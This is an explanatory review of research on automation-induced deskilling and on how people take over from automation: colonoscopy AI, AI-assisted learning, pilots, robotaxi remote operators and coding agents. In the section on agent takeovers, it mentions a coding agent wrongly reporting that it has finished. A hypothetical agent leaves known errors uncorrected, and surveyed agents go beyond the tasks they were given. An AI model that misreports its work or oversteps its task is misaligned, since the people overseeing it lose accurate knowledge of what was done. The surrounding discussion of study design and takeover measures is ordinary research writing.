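*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports another objection, that two secondary measures did not fall significantly. This objection is weak for the number of adenomas per examination, which fell from 0.54 to 0.43 (p = .07), about the same proportion as the main measure. The number of advanced adenomas hardly changed, which is more reassuring, although advanced adenomas may be easier to see.

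Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, argue that doctors may be shifting attention from spotting growths to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately and to schedule regular practice with the AI off. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials. They also cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that excessive automation has diminished pilots' manual skills, a more pessimistic view of hand-flying than Casner's.

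### Attempts to find the same effect

The closest thing to a replication found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

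| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. But for the experienced doctors, the lower end of the confidence interval is an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, so the study can't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and more than a year passed between the two periods, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss.

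Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the doctors in their own study had stopped. Both results could be right if the effect wears off after doctors stop using AI. Researchers could check this by looking separately at each doctor's first 20 or so examinations after the AI was removed, since an average over 100 examinations could hide a brief dip.

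Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, put AI in half the examination rooms of a Japanese hospital and found no decline in detection in the other half over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring, but it wrongly says that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors in that study were experienced. The patients in the Japanese hospital's two sets of rooms also may not have been comparable. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors found more cancers in the rooms without AI, and suggested that AI distracts doctors from serious growths. The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* attributes the difference to unmeasured factors, which could equally have affected the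 main result.

### Taking away AI help in experiments

Experimenters can assign AI help at random, whereas the colonoscopy studies did not randomize overall exposure to AI. But these experiments are short. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems and gave some participants an AI assistant with access to the answers. They then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems.

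In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57 per cent of these and the control group 74 per cent. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, and people in the AI group could pass that check by copying. In a second experiment, with 585 people, they screened everyone beforehand and removed the control group's help panel. The gap shrank to 6 points (71 against 77 per cent, p = .019).

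Fifteen minutes with an assistant is unlikely to erase what someone learned at school. The control group had just practised, and the AI group may have been less willing to try because there was no penalty for wrong answers. A test of lost skill should therefore give people a reason to do their best.

Other results are mixed. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Karny and others that found no later loss of skill.

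For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers complete programming tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, and those without one averaged 67 per cent, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The developers with the assistant had learned less, rather than lost a skill they already had. A before-and-after test would miss this effect in people who have used automation since they were trained, because they have no earlier skill to lose. Researchers could detect it only by comparing them with people who learned without automation.

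*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to lost awareness than lost skill. In the study, 54 students built a small web game, either with an agent that edited the code or with a chatbot that gave only general snippets. The two groups had similar background knowledge, but the students who used the agent scored much lower on questions about their own code. They could have seemed fit to take over that code on a general programming test, even though they didn't understand it.

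### Separating lost skill from lost awareness

Researchers can separate a lack of skill from poor awareness or time pressure by giving some people a full briefing and as much time as they want before they resume the task. If they then perform normally, the trouble was awareness or time pressure. If they still do badly, a lack of skill is more likely.

Suppose researchers test pilots who have relied on automation for years and similar pilots who regularly navigate by hand. Half of each group take over suddenly and half after a briefing. These are invented scores for the navigation that follows:

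| | Sudden takeover | Takeover after a briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Years of automation | 50% | 70% |
| Regular manual practice | 75% | 85% |

The briefing narrows the gap between the groups from 25 points to 15. About 10 points therefore come from the automation users' greater difficulty in catching up with the situation. Lost skill could explain the other 15, but the groups may also have differed from the start, so earlier scores for the same pilots would make the case for lost skill much stronger. The test also needs many participants, because detecting a change in a gap takes about twice as many people per condition as detecting a gap of the same size.

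The briefing should cover the aircraft's position, speed and course, any faults, and what the automation was doing. It shouldn't include what to do next, because working that out is one of the skills being measured. Before handing over control, the experimenter should ask the pilot questions like those in a freeze test and correct any wrong answers. Otherwise, a pilot who misheard the briefing would appear to lack skill.

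Keeping track of a changing situation is also a skill, and Casner's pilots seemed to have lost it. A briefing at the start tells pilots what the situation is, so the manual period should last long enough for that information to go out of date, perhaps 20 minutes with several changes of course. A pilot who begins well and then loses track of the situation has a different problem from one who can't hold a heading.

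If a deficit remains, the researchers can let the person practise for an hour and test them again in a new scenario. A quick recovery would suggest that the skill was rusty and that short refresher sessions might be enough. The score from before the practice still matters most for safety, because people have to take over in an emergency without practising first.

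## Applying the measures to remote operators and software agents

A pilot who takes over from an autopilot has at least been sitting in the aircraft. Someone who helps a robotaxi from a control room was not in the car, and may have been helping a different one moments earlier. A programmer who takes over from an AI agent, a program that carries out a long task by itself, may have to pick up hours of work that nobody watched.

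Much of the method for testing drivers still works. Researchers need to state when timing starts and stops, score noticing separately from recovering, and count the people who never respond. But they have to redesign the measures of delay, and for software agents they also need new measures of quality.

### Advising a car and driving it

*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes from a distance, from remote assistance, in which the person advises a car that keeps driving itself. Only remote driving is a full takeover, because in remote assistance the person takes over one decision, such as which way to go round an obstacle.

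Aurora (2026) and six other companies described their remote operations in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. All except Tesla say their staff don't drive the cars. Tesla's staff can take direct control as a last resort, but only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can't drive it faster than 10 mph.

A remotely supervised car usually handles immediate danger itself. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes the steps of a remote takeover, based on interviews with experts. The car alerts the operator while bringing itself to a safe stop. The operator connects, assesses the scene and takes over only once the car is in a safe state. A slow operator is therefore more likely to leave a car blocking a lane than to cause a collision, so a test should record how long the car waits as well as any collisions.

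### Four parts of the delay

The total delay has four parts, which need different remedies. The times below are for an invented request from a car stopped behind a badly parked lorry.

| Part | What it covers | Example (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Network delay | Sending the request and video to the operator, and the answer back to the car | 0.3 |
| Time to notice | From the request appearing on the screen until the operator opens it | 4 |
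| Time to understand | From opening the request until the operator starts to enter an answer | 15 |
| Time to act | From starting the answer until sending it | 12 |

A faster network would save very little of these 31.3 seconds. A better alarm might shorten the time to notice, and a simpler way to enter the answer might shorten the time to act. The boundary between understanding and acting is approximate, because an operator can start drawing a path while still working out where it should go.

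The times in the example are close to those Nick, Käppler and Deml report in *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*. They showed 18 people recorded road scenes in which a car needed help. On average, people took 28.1 seconds to answer by labelling the obstacle, 33.6 seconds by drawing a path and 36.3 seconds by tapping points along a path. The differences were not statistically significant (p = .135).

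These times cover understanding and acting, but not noticing. They also got shorter during the session, at least partly because each scene appeared three times. Each new request came only 3 to 8 seconds after the previous answer, so people were always waiting for one. The experiment is useful for estimating how long an answer takes, but it provides little evidence about operators who aren't expecting a request.

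Waymo's letter says that its cars receive advice after an average of "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the time the person takes to answer. Some requests are simple, such as checking whether a car is clean, so this average doesn't contradict the laboratory results. It is also hard to interpret because the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. The remaining requests may be unusually hard, while some of the slowest answers may be missing because the car resolved the request first. Researchers should treat the answer time for a request that the car resolves as unknown, as they would the takeover time in a test that automatic braking cuts short.

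### When network delay matters

Network delay matters most in remote driving, where it affects every correction the driver makes. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured the delay in both directions between operator and car. They put motion sensors on the operator's steering wheel and the car's. When the car's wheel moved, a light came on in front of the car's camera, and a sensor on the operator's screen detected the light.

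The total delay, from steering and video combined, was about 500 milliseconds over commercial 4G and 5G networks. Up to 60 per cent of it came from sending the steering command and turning the car's wheel, so measuring only the video delay could have missed more than half of the total. The car was parked, and the delay may vary more when a car is moving.

In half a second, a car travels 2.2 metres at Tesla's limit of 10 mph and 15 metres at 108 km/h. Provost and colleagues cite one study that recommended a maximum delay of 170 milliseconds and another in which performance began to suffer at 100 milliseconds and became unacceptable above 500. There is no agreed maximum delay, but half a second is probably too long for driving except at very low speeds.

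Advice is less sensitive to network delay. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to its centres in the Philippines, so a round trip to the Philippines takes about 0.2 seconds longer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, criticises the companies for setting their own limits and gives average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. It acknowledges that no research has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous.

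An extra 0.2 seconds of delay hardly matters if the operator needs 30 seconds to answer. A more serious risk is that conditions on the road change during those 30 seconds. The companies say their cars check the operator's advice against what their sensors detect and reject anything unsafe, so a test should also measure how often the cars reject bad advice.

### Fast answers can be wrong

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, describes a Waymo robotaxi that stopped in Austin in January 2026 for a school bus picking up children. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car accepted the wrong answer and drove past the bus.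 Nobody was hit.

The remote agent was in the United States, so the longer delay to Waymo's overseas staff can't explain the mistake. The investigators have not yet determined the cause, and their account doesn't include the response time. But the car had already stopped correctly when it requested help, so the answer seems to have made things worse. A test that counted every answered request as a success would have missed this.

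Waymo says it scores its agents on correctness and handling time. Motional measures whether its agents complete the request and how long they take to connect and resolve it. The letters give no results for either company. A company could measure accuracy by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into its agents' normal work, including scenes in which the car should stay where it is.

### Several cars at once

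Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for more than 3,000 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as overseeing the cars, but Waymo says they only answer requests and don't monitor any car continuously. If so, the agents are out of the loop until a request arrives, and then have to build their understanding of the scene from nothing.

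When 3,000 cars rely on 70 people for help, rather than each having its own driver, waiting for a free agent can become part of the takeover time. If each request occupied an agent for 30 seconds, the 70 agents could answer at most 8,400 requests an hour, or 2.8 per car. Queues would form well below that rate because requests don't arrive at even intervals. Outsiders can't estimate the real waiting time because, as the senator complained in the report, none of the seven companies disclosed how often people step in.

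Colley and colleagues tested the effect of several requests arriving together. In their simulation, 23 people guided one to four cars through roadworks by drawing a path, placing points or choosing from paths the car suggested. With more cars, people missed more requests and left stopped cars waiting longer. Choosing from suggested paths worked best, and drawing paths led to many more missed requests with four cars.

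The time limit probably exaggerated the effect. People had 120 seconds no matter how many cars needed help, so with four cars they had only 30 seconds for each, and each car needed several inputs. The experiment shows that people can become overloaded, but not how many cars one person can safely handle in ordinary work.

It also shows why researchers should calculate scores per car. The score for the cars' total distance from the middle of their lanes rose from 168 with one car to 686 with four. If all four had been steered as well as the single car, the total would have been about 674, so nearly all of the increase came from having more cars. A separate score, averaged across the requests, rose much less, from 100 to 125.

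### What a remote operator knows

A remote operator can't feel the car move and may not hear the traffic. Freeze questions can still test what the operator knows, but they should also cover mistakes that a driver can't make, such as confusing one car's problem with another's. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) instead had ten people watch eight road videos and, when each one stopped, describe what was happening and what could happen next. These open descriptions avoid hinting at what matters, but they are harder to score because someone who doesn't mention a cyclist may have seen one and thought it unimportant.

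Measures of takeover quality carry over more easily to remote driving. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) analysed data from remote driving on city streets in Las Vegas. The researchers treated harsh braking, acceleration and steering as signs that the safety driver in the car was more likely to need to step in. Such manoeuvres became less common as the remote drivers gained experience. A delayed video link can itself make steering jerky, so the right baseline is the same person driving the same route from inside the car.

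Operators can also step in when the car needs no help. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) reports that a visual alert reduced these unnecessary interventions. A test that includes only real problems can't detect such interventions, so it would give a good score to an operator who intervenes every time.

### Taking over from a software agent

When a coding agent stops halfway through a task, the files usually stay as they are until someone looks at them. The person taking over may have no deadline like the 7 seconds before a crash, although a broken website can still lose money every minute. A slow takeover may therefore be a careful one, and the person often chooses the time budget.

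The person taking over also inherits a different situation. A driver needs to know where the other cars are now, while a programmer may need to know what the agent did an hour ago, which files it changed, which changes it finished and what it assumed. Most of this is recorded, but the record can be too long to read in full.

Research on interruptions uses a measure called *resumption lag*, the time from the end of an interruption to the person's first action on the original task. *Task Interruption* (Altmann and Trafton, 2004) measured it in 96 students who were planning missions for simulated tanks. The computer interrupted each student 30 times with another task that lasted 30 to 45 seconds. Students took an average of 3.8 seconds to make their first mouse click after an interruption, compared with 1.9 seconds between clicks in normal work, so the interruption added about 1.9 seconds.

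Altmann and Trafton also tested whether seeing the task just before an interruption helped people resume it. A warning appeared 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds before the interruption. During the warning, half the students could still see their work and the others saw a blank screen. Seeing the work reliably shortened the resumption lag only with the 8-second warning (p < .03), and the effect across all four warning times was not quite significant (p = .06). The difference seems to come from slower resumption after a blank screen rather than faster resumption by those who could see their work.

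Later evidence strengthens the case for cues. *Contextual Cues Aid Recovery From Interruption*, by Hodgetts and Jones, found that people resumed simple puzzles sooner if they could prepare before the interruption. Changing the visual cues while they were away made it harder to pick up where they had left off. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, by Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, tested interruptions of up to about a minute and found that people took longer to resume after longer and more demanding ones.

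Taking over from an agent is likely to be harder. The agent may have worked for hours, and it changes the files that could have reminded the programmer what to do. If the agent started the task, the programmer has no earlier train of thought to recover. The 3.8 seconds therefore doesn't indicate how long a takeover should take. Resumption lag also ends at the first action, even if it is a mistake, so it has the same weakness as timing a driver until their hands reach the wheel.

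### Measures for agent takeovers

The following measures adapt the driving ones to work that a person inherits from an agent.

| Measure | Definition | Nearest driving measure |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first look | From the agent stopping or raising an alert until the person opens its log or the files it changed | First look at the road |
| Time to first correct action | From the same starting point until the person first makes a change that experts judge right for the state of the work at that moment | Takeover time, plus the choice of manoeuvre |
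| Errors carried over | Faults the agent made that remain when the person says the work is finished | None |
| Errors added | Faults the person introduces, including any they later fix | Driving errors |
| Rework | How much of the agent's work the person undoes or repeats, and the time this takes | None |
| Questions about what the agent did | Correct answers about what it finished, why it stopped and what will happen next | Freeze questions |

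Experimenters should report separately how much of the rework was necessary. Replacing faulty code is part of a good takeover, but discarding correct code because it is hard to understand is wasted work caused by the handback.

If a software agent wrongly reports that it has finished, there is no alert from which to time the person's response. As with a silent failure in a car, timing has to start from the agent's first mistake or from when a careful observer could first have noticed it.

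### A failed database change

Suppose an online shop wants to convert its 10,000 stored prices from dollars to cents. It closes for maintenance, and an AI agent multiplies the prices by 100 in batches of 1,000. In the first batch, the agent's script rounds each price to the nearest dollar, which makes 300 prices wrong. The agent fixes the script but doesn't correct those prices. After six batches, the database connection fails, and the agent stops and alerts a programmer.

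| Minutes after the alert | What the programmer does |
|---|---|
| 9 | Opens the agent's message, which says that the connection failed |
| 10 | Runs the script again from the beginning |
| 16 | Notices that a $12 mug now costs $1,200, and reads the agent's log |
| 22 | Divides the first 6,000 prices by 100 |
| 30 | Checks 20 prices at random, finds nothing wrong and reopens the shop |

The time to first look is 9 minutes. The takeover seems to take only one minute if it is measured like resumption lag, from when the programmer turns to the task until the first action. But that action multiplied 6,000 prices by 100 for a second time. The programmer took the first correct action at 22 minutes, after spending 12 minutes making and undoing the mistake.

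The programmer added 6,000 errors and later removed them all, so the only errors carried over are the agent's 300 rounded prices, which remained wrong. The programmer also repeated all 6,000 of the agent's conversions, although only those 300 needed more work. A report needs to examine both the finished database and the programmer's actions, because using the database alone would put all the blame on the agent, and using the actions alone would miss the 300 wrong prices.

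The final check was also too small. If 3 per cent of prices are wrong, a random sample of 20 has a 54 per cent chance of containing no errors (0.97²⁰). The programmer would need to check about 100 prices to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. An experimenter who plants errors in the agent's work should compare every price with the correct price rather than rely on the programmer's check.

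Before the programmer changed anything, an experimenter could have asked four questions:

1. Which prices has the agent already converted?
2. Why did it stop?
3. Did it change its script along the way, and does that affect any finished batches?
4. What would happen if you ran the script again from the beginning?

This programmer could have answered only the second question with confidence. The database doesn't change during the questions, so they disturb the task less than freezing a driving simulation would. They might still prompt the programmer to read the log, so, as with drivers, it would be best to question some people and let others continue without interruption.

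The experiment also needs a baseline. Some programmers could run the conversion themselves, using a script with the same rounding mistake, until the same connection failure. If they recovered after 5 minutes and those who took over from the agent needed 13, both measured from the first look, inheriting the work would have added about 8 minutes. Another group could restore the original prices and start again. If they finished sooner with fewer errors, starting over would have been better than continuing the half-finished work.

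### What studies of coding agents have measured

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of software developers who use coding agents, 57 per cent of whom said they watch the agent and step in when needed. They stepped in mainly when the agent departed from what they had asked for, went beyond the task or took the wrong direction. They also wanted agents to pause and check in at the kinds of points where they had seen agents go wrong.

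In the terms used for drivers, these developers are on the loop, and they choose to make many of their takeovers without being asked. The survey didn't time the takeovers or test whether the corrections worked. Developers may also overstate how closely they watch. Researchers could check this by comparing developers' answers with logs of when they opened the agent's output and when the agent first went off course.

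The survey also cites a study of 600 code changes that agents proposed and reviewers rejected, some because they included unwanted features. A rejection shows that someone found a problem, but it is not a takeover unless that person then finishes the work.

*Handoff Debt* (2026) comes closer to a takeover experiment, but the successor is another AI agent. The researchers interrupted a coding agent after its first edit, after its first test result or after its first edit following a failure. A second agent then continued from the same files. The researchers gave it one of four kinds of information about the earlier work, so that any difference in the results would come from the information and not the files. They wanted to capture problems such as unexplained edits, hidden assumptions and missing test results.

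Neither study measured how quickly or how well a person takes over from an agent. The experiment with students found that they understood less of their own code after using an agent, but it didn't test their ability to resume the work. Researchers could use the *Handoff Debt* design with programmers in place of the second agent. For the price conversion, one group could get only the half-finished database, another the full log, and a third a short note saying that batches one to six were done and that batch one contained rounding errors. If the note shortened the time to the first correct action but left people less able to answer questions about the log, it would suit a simple handback better than one in which the agent had made a mistake it hadn't detected.
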